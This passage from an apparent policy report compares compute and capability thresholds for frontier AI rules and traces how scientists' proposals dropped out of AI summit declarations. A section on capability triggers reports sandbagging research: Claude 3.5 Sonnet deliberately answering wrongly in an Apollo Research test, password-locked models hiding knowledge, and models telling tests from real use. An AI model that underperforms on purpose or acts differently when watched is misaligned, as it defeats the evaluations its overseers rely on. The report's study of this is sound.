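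Large training runs are hard to hide. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as tens of thousands of homes, and somebody has to sell the chips and connect the power. But outsiders who know a data centre exists don't know how many operations went into training one model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on what companies report and have no independent technical way to check it. A company that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁵, and perhaps only its own staff would know.

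Any workable rule needs a boundary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from outside experts, calls thresholds imperfect because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a sudden step. It recommends pragmatic compromises between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. Compute is a good compromise as long as it tracks capability reasonably well, and critics make their best arguments when they dispute that it does.

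### How capable models stay below the threshold

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such rules. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from the United Arab Emirates. Within a year, much smaller models outperformed it, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. By the formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

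Better algorithms explain much of this. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms improve 2.5 times a year. At that rate, results that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would take about 6.4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table used almost exactly that much compute, which is below even the European threshold for systemic risk.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a number of tests. The small models needed relatively little compute because they copied reasoning methods that had taken much more compute to develop in the large model.

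An early version of New York's RAISE Act, posted on the State Senate website, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. A later version covered distilled models only if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final amendment, which brought the law closer to California's, has no distillation clause. Both laws now cover a distilled model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and using that much compute would defeat much of the purpose of distilling it.

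Fine-tuning creates a similar gap, because the amount of compute used in a modification is a poor indicator of its purpose. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A group could spend 1% of the original compute, about half a million dollars at the prices above, on making the model better at hacking and remain far below that limit.

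### Computing at the time of use

A model can improve its answers by doing more computing after training, which complicates compute thresholds more than any other development. It can reason at length before replying, or make many attempts and keep the best. Engineers call the computing done while a model is in use "inference".

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The paper also summarises work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who identified extra inference as one of four ways to get around a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already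 trained model.

Even heavy use of a model by one person takes very little compute compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a user has it make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. One H100 could do this in about an hour at the efficiency of a training run, or in several hours at the lower efficiency common in practice.

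Adding inference compute to the legal total would achieve little. A popular chatbot would quickly pass any threshold by answering millions of harmless questions, while one attacker's use would add almost nothing to the total. Regulators would have to look at what people do with models. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. None of the twenty would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

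### Should the threshold go up or down?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As algorithms improve, models below it become as capable as the ones it was written for. It also covers a growing number of models far behind the frontier, because companies keep spending more on training. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it grows 64-fold in three years.

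The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated that only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, had exceeded 10²⁶. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶.

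Whether this is a problem depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to supervise the few most advanced developers, whose models have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would include a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the rule is meant to catch dangerous abilities, the threshold should fall unless society gets better at defending itself. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help somebody make a biological weapon in 2023, an equally capable model is just as dangerous in 2026, even if it is far behind the leaders.

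France and Germany were thinking mainly of the burden on companies, while Anthropic says its lower figure reflects the compute it may take to train a potentially dangerous model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise the limits regularly. This would help with setting the numbers, but the panel would first need to know whether the limits were meant to reduce the burden on companies or to cover potentially dangerous models.

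Researchers who design international treaties disagree even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals with specific limits on training compute. Their thresholds for banning training altogether range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lowest would ban both models in the worked examples, and the highest is roughly what the leading companies use now.

### The opposite weakness of capability triggers

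A rule based on capability avoids these problems in principle. A small, distilled model that can break into a power company's network crosses the threshold no matter how little compute it took to train. This is presumably why the scientists preferred capability triggers. But to apply such a rule, somebody has to find out what the model can do.

A capability trigger requires a model to test. An evaluator can examine a partly trained version, but by then the developer has already spent much of the money and has weights that someone could steal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers often discover capabilities only after release, and they ask for research on predicting them before training. Until that research succeeds, governments can't use a capability trigger to decide which planned training runs to look at. The Beijing scientists wanted training runs to be registered, and compute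 is the only practical trigger for that.

The model may also fail the test on purpose. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and documents explaining that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers. The situation was artificial and the sums harmless, but a legal capability threshold would create the same kind of incentive, because a high score would bring restrictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises a report chaired by Bengio, which found that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, making the tests less reliable.

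Developers also have an incentive to make their models do badly on tests that trigger rules. *AI Sandbagging* (2024) showed that a model can be trained to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities, and to reveal the hidden knowledge when given a password. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Doing badly on a test doesn't change how much compute was used to train a model. A company can lie about that amount, but it would have to falsify records that an auditor could compare with electricity bills and chip logs.

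Even if developers don't game a test, someone has to set the pass mark. Competent experts can disagree about whether a model gives "real help" to a terrorist, and a company facing a large fine will find an expert who says that it doesn't. Keeping the test secret, as under Trump's order of June 2026, makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to fail, but developers then can't work out whether they are covered, which matters less while the scheme is voluntary.

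### Using both

Compute and capability triggers work best at different stages. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold can be required to notify an authority and prepare for testing. Capability tests can then determine how strict the precautions should be. If the model turns out to be harmless, its developer would only have had to complete some paperwork and a round of tests.

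California law already contains parts of this arrangement. It uses compute to decide which models are covered, then requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic also proposes starting with compute, but says a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

The hardest case for a compute trigger is a dangerous model that took little compute to train. The EU at least has a legal answer, because the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. But somebody has to notice the model first, which is fairly likely if thousands of people are using it and much less likely if a small company has trained it for a few million dollars and told nobody.

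## How the summit texts were written and where the demands dropped out

Officials write most of a summit declaration before the summit, so ministers usually have little left to change when they approve it. The host government decides what the meeting is for, drafts a text and sends it to the other governments, which ask for changes. Governments don't vote on the text. One that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the host softens it, and one that dislikes the whole text can refuse to sign. A proposal therefore has the best chance if it reaches the host before the first draft, and almost none if it arrives in the last week.

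The scientists released their first statement the day before the Bletchley summit. The public record for that summit is good enough to follow the declaration's text over eight weeks. Less is public about the later summits, with a few official accounts from Seoul, one leaked draft from Paris and almost nothing from New Delhi.

### Eight weeks of British preparation

On 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the Oxford statement, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. They were a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of good uses of AI. The closest they came to regulation was a phrase about supporting "national and international frameworks". In the same week, the prime minister's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other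 governments and some frontier AI companies.

Researchers had ways to be heard before the summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four preparatory events in October, held with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, and says the results will "feed directly into the Summit planning". The Royal Society's event, on AI risks across the scientific disciplines, was on 25 October, the same day officials hoped to finish the wording of the declaration.

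Some of the Oxford signatories also knew the British government well. Sana Khareghani, for instance, used to run its Office for Artificial Intelligence. The Center for Human-Compatible AI says one purpose of the Ditchley Park meeting earlier in October was to inform "intergovernmental processes". Participants could therefore have passed their ideas on before publishing them, though no public document shows that anyone did.

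The target date of 25 October comes from Bloomberg, which obtained a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the UK government's published version of the text that governments agreed on 1 November.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
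|---|---|
| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI models | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | Narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

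Negotiators took the word "dangerous" out of every passage that Bloomberg had quoted, and it does not appear anywhere in the final declaration. They also replaced the idea that an AI system might pursue influence for itself, one of the scientists' main worries, with wording vague enough to cover a badly designed chatbot.

All but the last of these changes concern how to describe the danger. The passages on what developers should do hardly changed, and both versions refer to developers' "particularly strong responsibility" and to "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans. None of the passages that Bloomberg quoted mentions a spending share, a register, a licence, liability or a compute figure. Bloomberg did not print the whole draft, so one of these could have been elsewhere in it, but a reporter who found a plan to license AI models would probably have led with it. Most likely,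 British officials never included the demands, so no other government had to remove them.

The leaked papers do record other requests. The European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration and an approach consistent with its AI legislation, which was still being negotiated. The British proposed follow-up meetings every six months and a yearly report by academics from different countries. Bengio chairs the report that resulted.

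An early version of the *Science* paper went online on 24 October, a day before the wording of the Bletchley declaration was due to be final, and the Oxford statement came out six days after that deadline. Lateness is therefore a good explanation for why the declaration left out their demands. It is a poor explanation for the omissions at Seoul, which took place more than six months after the Oxford statement, or at Paris, which came five months after the Venice meeting.

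### What delegates said at the roundtables

On the first day at Bletchley, delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries of the sessions, which British officials discussed with each chair. Some of what delegates said went much further than the declaration governments agreed on the same day.

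In the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, delegates thought greater restrictions, or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable. The Oxford scientists had not asked for a pause. Teo's group added that such measures would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around them.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the session on what developers should do. Its summary calls the companies' own safety policies "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. It also says those policies should be in place within months, not years. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the session for scientists. Delegates there wanted off switches that nobody can remove, and thought the burden of proof on safety should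 stay with "the vendors of AI". Licensing rests on the same principle, though the summary doesn't mention a licence.

Licensing itself was a listed topic at another roundtable, on what national policymakers should do, alongside monitoring, accountability and open-source models. The chair was Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. According to the summary, regulation and innovation can go "hand in hand", with product safety laws and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) as examples. The summary doesn't mention licensing, and this is the only place in the Bletchley records where one of the five demands visibly drops out between the topic description and the summary. Perhaps nobody had much to say about it, or the group disagreed and the chair recorded only what everyone could accept.

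In the session on AI's effects on society, delegates wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on liability, privacy and intellectual property apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues made a similar request in *Science* seven months later, as part of a broader demand.

Several groups supported more research. McLean's group wanted a shared list of open research questions and new kinds of AI system that are safe by design. The session on international cooperation made coordinated safety research one of its priorities for the next 12 months. No summary mentions how much anyone should spend on research.

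Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the Oxford signatories, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, which warned that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. In closing remarks quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he said that national safety institutes would not be enough and that countries needed "an AI safety network". The leaders at Seoul adopted a similar aim in their declaration. Governments launched the network of institutes in November 2024 without China as a member.

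The second day's roundtables, on 2 November, were for ministers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of them cover skills, fraud detection, translation, climate change and the risk that deepfakes would disrupt elections, but not licensing, registration, liability or spending. Each summary is only a few bullet points long, so these omissions are weak evidence about what people said. Still, the tougher ideas probably came mostly from mixed groups, and ministers talked about other things when they met mainly with each other.

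### The policies that Bletchley put off

The best evidence about the demands is the Chair's Summary, which the UK government published on 2 November. A chair's summary is the host's account, so it can include proposals that other governments would have struck from a joint declaration. This one lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and agreed to take up again at the summits in South Korea and France.

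The first, which several participants suggested, was to give companies' voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". At Oxford, the scientists wanted a more specific version of this, in which registration, audits and risk reports would all be compulsory.

The second comes close to licensing. Someone suggested that in certain circumstances developers should have to prove a model is safe before deploying it, and that it should be presumed dangerous until they do. The rule could apply above a capability threshold, creating "gates" for a model to pass through, or to the current generation of models. The latter version was stricter than the licensing that Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science*. The summary does not specify who would decide whether a model passes, but if a government did, the approval would be a licence.

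Other items correspond to smaller parts of the scientists' programme. One was for governments to test models early in training, which fits the Oxford demand for proof of safety during training. Another was an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure. A third would have had governments set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise" its users, which relates to the predictions the Oxford scientists wanted from developers.

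The remaining items were a debate about open models, the danger to elections, and the need to share AI's benefits widely.

The table follows five of the eight through the later summits.

| Policy put off at Bletchley | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing for voluntary commitments | More voluntary commitments | No | No |
| Proof of safety before deployment | Thresholds, but no duty to prove anything | No | No |
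| Government testing during training | Outside evaluation, with no stage given | No | No |
| Infallible off-switch | Human oversight | No | No |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a main aim |

Inclusion, the last item on the list, was the only one that every later summit took up, and few governments would oppose it. The word "inclusivity" is in the title of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and "inclusive" is in the title of the Paris statement. The Paris summit also returned to disinformation, which is part of the concern about elections.

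The idea of gates survived until the Seoul summit, but the companies took it over. In a statement released by the UK government, Donelan said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on where risks become severe. This left the decision about release to the developers, and the governments still hadn't answered the question of severe risk at the Paris summit.

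The Chair's Summary has two limits as evidence. It rarely identifies who made a suggestion, so the proposal for gates could have come from a minister, a professor or the head of a company. Many of the discussions also took place on or after 1 November, the day governments agreed the declaration, so a policy first raised then could not have been dropped from the text.

No public document shows that any government proposed including a safety spending share, registration, licensing, developer liability or a compute trigger in any of the summit texts. Participants at Bletchley discussed proof of safety and liability under existing law, but there is no sign that anyone raised the spending share or registration in the sessions there.

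The same is true of a compute trigger, although the leaders came close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended the final closed session with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, and the heads of AI companies. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) recalls that they discussed how to define thresholds of "capability or model complexity" that make a system dangerous. Complexity might have meant computing power, but the scientists did not propose a compute threshold until the following March.

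### What the British wanted

Six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the UK's "answer is not to rush to regulate." He called this a point of principle, because Britain believed in innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

This is a fair argument against a detailed licensing law, and Anthropic's chief executive later made a similar one. It is much weaker against registration, because registration is a way for governments to learn about what they don't understand. Sunak's remedy was to build expertise inside government. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", so Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce and would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. But the institute would depend on companies agreeing to give it access.

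Sunak's stated goal for the declaration was also modest. He wanted the first international statement about the nature of the risks, and the summit achieved that. The demands were missing from the declaration partly because the host had asked governments to agree on what the risks were, while most of the demands were for measures to address them.

Clifford explained the negotiating plan in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*. The British expected the part of the summit that included everyone "to be thin", with a thicker second layer of agreement among Western countries. The thin layer was the Bletchley Declaration, and the thicker one was the leaders' testing agreement of 2 November. Under that agreement, according to the UK government, governments would work with others that had "aligned interests".

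### China's signature

It would be natural to blame the thinness on China, but the evidence doesn't support this very well. China is not among the parties to the testing agreement, and that text has no licensing, registration or liability either. If Western governments had wanted those measures and only China stood in the way, they could have agreed to them there. (Cuéllar wrote a week later that China had joined the commitment to test models before release, but the British list doesn't include it.)

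When the British team travelled to Beijing before the summit, Clifford found Chinese officials unexpectedly willing to talk, and compares the experience to "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, whose chairman signed the Oxford statement, the team heard a presentation on AI risks, including autonomous replication and weapons of mass destruction, in almost the same terms that Western safety researchers use. Clifford thought China was receptive partly because it felt behind in AI at the time, and doubted that even the thin declaration would have been possible six months later.

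*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which the organisers did not acknowledge at the time.

Six months later, China sent representatives to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign the ministerial statement. The British announcement praises China's engagement but doesn't explain why it didn't sign. The Seoul statement covers dangerous capabilities in more detail than any other summit text. China's absence from the signatories may have made that detail easier to agree on, but two texts are too few to prove it, and the ministers also had six more months of work behind them. China later signed the far weaker texts in Paris and New Delhi.

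### The American position

In 2023 the American government preferred voluntary commitments for the time being but did not oppose binding rules. Seven companies signed a set of commitments at the White House in July and later published safety policies for the Bletchley summit at Britain's request. President Biden issued his order on reporting training runs two days before the summit opened.

The United States already had a form of registration at home when it signed a declaration that didn't include one. The most likely reason is that American officials saw registration as a matter for national law, as the Oxford scientists did in their text. A requirement that rested on a single president's order would also have been awkward to put in an international agreement.

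The American position hardened under President Trump. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then signed the New Delhi declaration, which shows that the text contained little that could count as governance.

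### Companies at the table

Companies had more access to the summits than any other group outside government. Clifford and Black were talking to frontier developers from the first week of formal preparations, and company heads sat with national leaders in the closed session at Bletchley. Civil society groups had one meeting with Donelan before those preparations began, but Fortune (2023) reported that many complained the organisers had shut them out. Cuéllar was an outsider who did get in. His think tank advised the British on the summit and argued for a commitment to testing before release.

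Fortune also attributed the character of the declaration to a "flurry of lobbying" beforehand, but didn't say who had lobbied or for what. Clifford recalled arriving with a focus on what Britain wanted in AI and what it could trade for it, then finding that every conversation with a large technology company was also about other business, including an online safety bill that some of the companies disliked. The government therefore had reasons to avoid another dispute with them.

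But access doesn't prove that the companies influenced the text. No leaked letter or memo shows a company asking to remove one of the scientists' demands, and in 2023 some executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, were themselves asking for regulation. The companies' presence had its clearest effect at Seoul, where their voluntary commitments took the place a legal duty might have had. Governments that could announce promises from 16 developers had less need to show progress on laws, and the companies could write the promises in terms they could accept.

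The South Korean hosts had commercial interests of their own. South Korea is one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, and its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, looked forward to sharing successful examples of the low-power AI chips that the ministerial statement recommends. No published draft shows who proposed that recommendation, but it illustrates how a host's priorities can enter a text about safety.

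### Paris turns to investment

France dropped "safety" from the name of its summit and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. In the AI Act negotiations, France had also argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models, which would have helped the French developer Mistral.

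The leaked Paris draft, which already had very little on AI risks, was dated twelve days before Vance spoke, so neither his speech nor the American refusal to sign can have removed the safety content. French officials may have kept the text mild in an unsuccessful attempt to win over the new American administration. The simpler explanation is that the French wanted a summit about investment and public benefit, and wrote a text to match.

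The United States and Britain seem to have had different reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and American officials also disliked the text's language on inclusion. A British government spokesman gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington. Whatever its reason, Britain did not publicly make its signature conditional on any of the ambitious policies on the list it had compiled.

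### India's aims and the next host

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. It had little reason to revive licensing, since its own approval rule of March 2024 had not lasted and its guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. Many of the countries attending had no frontier developer, so India also had good reason to focus on access to computing power and data.

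Before the summit, India ran a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". By then Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had dropped "safety" from the name of its own. The new heading would have suited both governments, but there is no public record of who asked for it.

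Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and otherwise to regulate AI mostly sector by sector, which doesn't suggest much interest in a general licensing system. The Bletchley participants agreed to return to the ambitious policies only in South Korea and France, so that commitment doesn't cover Geneva.

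## What the omissions show about scientists' influence

A government can leave a proposal out for reasons that have little to do with who made it, so the missing demands are not necessarily a defeat for the scientists. Five explanations fit at least part of the record, and each leads to a prediction that an outsider can check.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
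| Scientists can describe a danger but cannot make firms or states pay to reduce it | Governments accept research and discussion but refuse duties |
| Non-binding declarations never carry such measures | Precise measures are missing whoever proposes them, and turn up in binding texts |
| The scientists' influence ran through national law | Laws come after the scientists' statements and borrow from them |
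| The demands were contested or badly specified | Clear and widely supported demands do better than vague ones |
| The scientists changed their own priorities | The scientists drop a demand before governments leave it out |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### How experts persuade governments

Political scientists have studied groups like this for decades. Haas (1992), in the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, calls them epistemic communities: networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

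When officials face a new and technical problem, they often don't know what is in their country's interest, so they ask experts. The experts explain causes and likely consequences, which influences what the officials come to want. If some of the experts take posts in ministries or international bodies, their influence can outlast the original uncertainty.

Haas concludes that the distribution of power between countries still strongly limits what networks of experts achieve. A study in the same journal issue found that the economists who planned the post-war economy could agree only on matters outside the main political disputes.

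Critics think even this claims too much. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviews their objections. David Toke and Ronald Krebs argue that scholars too readily assume experts can reach decision-makers, and overlook rivals who may be more convincing. Krebs adds that experts may be advancing their own careers or their country's interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop believe that experts end up bargaining and joining coalitions like everybody else, in which case their knowledge isn't what persuades.

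Cross also lists the conditions under which earlier studies found experts persuasive. The AI scientists met several of them in 2023, because the problem was new and complicated, politicians were paying attention to it, and the scientists knew senior officials. They fell short on others. Experts are more persuasive when they have respected numbers, but nobody can measure the chance that an AI system will escape human control. Experts are also more persuasive when their goals suit the institutions they want to persuade, but most of the summits' hosts wanted investment at least as much as safety.

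One of Cross's conditions fits the summits especially well: experts have more success in setting the terms of a debate than in determining the final decision. At Bletchley, governments accepted something close to the scientists' account of the danger but adopted almost none of the rules they proposed.

### Knowledge without obligations

Governments still accepted a substantial amount. They commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs, with Ya-Qin Zhang as a senior adviser and Yi Zeng on its advisory panel. Several governments also set up testing institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. At Seoul, ministers agreed to work out together when a model's risks become severe.

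All of this helps governments learn about AI, and none of it requires a company to do anything. One would expect this if scientists can define a problem but cannot make anyone accept the burden of solving it. This explanation fits the summit texts better than any of the others, although governments were willing to spend public money. They avoided telling companies, or each other, what to do. They supported testing institutes, which cost them tens of millions, but never mentioned protecting whistleblowers, a promise that would have cost them almost nothing.

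Governments restrict companies when they have their own reasons to. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain American licences, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. The rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips abroad. The administration was therefore willing to use licensing against a rival, although it rejects licensing for safety. The scientists had not persuaded it that unsafe AI was a comparable threat.

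The institutions that produce knowledge are also vulnerable to political pressure. The American testing institute still exists, now as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which has raised doubts about their independence.

### Ozone and nuclear tests

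Scientists have sometimes obtained binding rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely. Haas counts ozone among the cases in which experts both framed the debate and identified specific policies for governments to adopt.

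The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, much as the Beijing scientists wanted to do with AI. Governments signed it before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. But a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits while working on substitutes. Refrigerators can run on other gases, but frontier models have no such substitute, because the abilities that make them dangerous are largely the ones customers are paying for.

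Scientists had only partial success in limiting nuclear tests. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could help detect underground explosions without many foreign inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea in negotiations, but the two sides couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The Americans asked for seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where both countries kept testing for more than 25 years.

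The seismic stations did not remove the political objection to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The Venice scientists' proposal for research into verification could face the same difficulty, because states may still refuse to open their data centres even if better instruments make it easier to check each other's declarations about AI training.

### What a non-binding text can contain

A summit declaration needs every signatory's consent, so perhaps such texts never contain a spending share or a licensing rule. If so, their omission from these declarations is weak evidence about scientists' influence.

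The AI summits fit this explanation fairly well, because governments' own tougher ideas disappeared too. At Bletchley, the British chair listed ambitious policies, including proof of safety before deployment, but these advanced no further at later summits than the scientists' statements did.

Other summits, however, have agreed on numbers. In a non-binding declaration in Wales in 2014, NATO leaders said that members spending less than 2% of GDP on defence would aim to reach that level within a decade. They also set a target of spending a fifth of defence budgets on major equipment, including related research and development. In 2021 the finance ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, backed a minimum corporate tax of at least 15%, and many countries have since put that rate into law. A promise to aim to spend one third of AI research funding on safety would therefore have had precedents.

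Powerful governments already wanted the defence spending and the tax before they wrote the texts. Making a text binding doesn't create that support where it is missing. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it doesn't include a register of models, a licensing system, a share of research spending for safety or a compute threshold either. The form of the summit texts made the demands harder to include, but the larger obstacle was that no leading government was asking for them.

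### Laws that resemble the demands

The scientists may have had more effect on national law than on summit declarations. Europe now registers the most capable models, and several governments require developers to report incidents or assess catastrophic risks. These measures appear to meet some of the scientists' requests.

But a law that resembles a demand doesn't prove that the demand led to it. Somebody else may have proposed the same thing earlier, or officials may have reached the same answer on their own. President Biden's reporting order, China's algorithm filings, the European Commission's liability proposal and Sam Altman's call for licensing all came before the Oxford statement, so it can't have led to them. Some of the scientists were already advising governments by then, so the dates are stronger evidence against the dialogues' influence than against that of the scientists who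 took part.

Haas calls the methods for demonstrating influence "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher has to identify the experts and what they believed, trace what they did, and show that they affected decision-makers at particular moments. The researcher also has to consider other explanations for the result, ideally by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

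Drafts of an AI law would offer some evidence of scientists' influence if a clause first appeared soon after officials met them. Testimony from the official who wrote the clause would be better, especially if that person had nothing to gain from crediting the scientists. Borrowed wording can also help if it is distinctive. A one-third share of spending for safety would be strong evidence because few others asked for it, but no government has adopted one. So many people proposed registration and compute thresholds that their adoption reveals little about the scientists' influence.

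The clearest case of influence involves Bengio as an individual. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. His group dealt with technical measures against the most serious risks, so a scientist helped write the text that developers would use to show they were complying with the AI Act. But the Act had already created the duties, and his appointment did not come from the dialogues.

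California's experience suggests the opposite. Bengio, Hinton and Russell publicly supported SB 1047, but the state instead enacted SB 53, which kept the parts of the earlier bill that produced information and dropped its strongest obligations.

### Evidence from China

The most direct testimony that the dialogues affected policy comes from Zhang, who says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have used the results as a reference. The remark deserves some weight because Zhang is well placed to hear what Chinese officials read. But it would be true even if a ministry had circulated the Beijing text and adopted nothing from it. No official has publicly named a rule that came from the dialogues.

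Chinese scientists have good access to policymakers. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to stay under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping.

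In February 2025 members of this circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. A document from the launch contains the best example in the public record of wording borrowed from the scientists. In Beijing the scientists had asked for registration so that governments could see the most advanced AI and have the means to act against the distribution and operation of dangerous models. The association wants the international community to stay informed about the most advanced systems and be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also calls for early-warning thresholds, as the scientists had in Venice.

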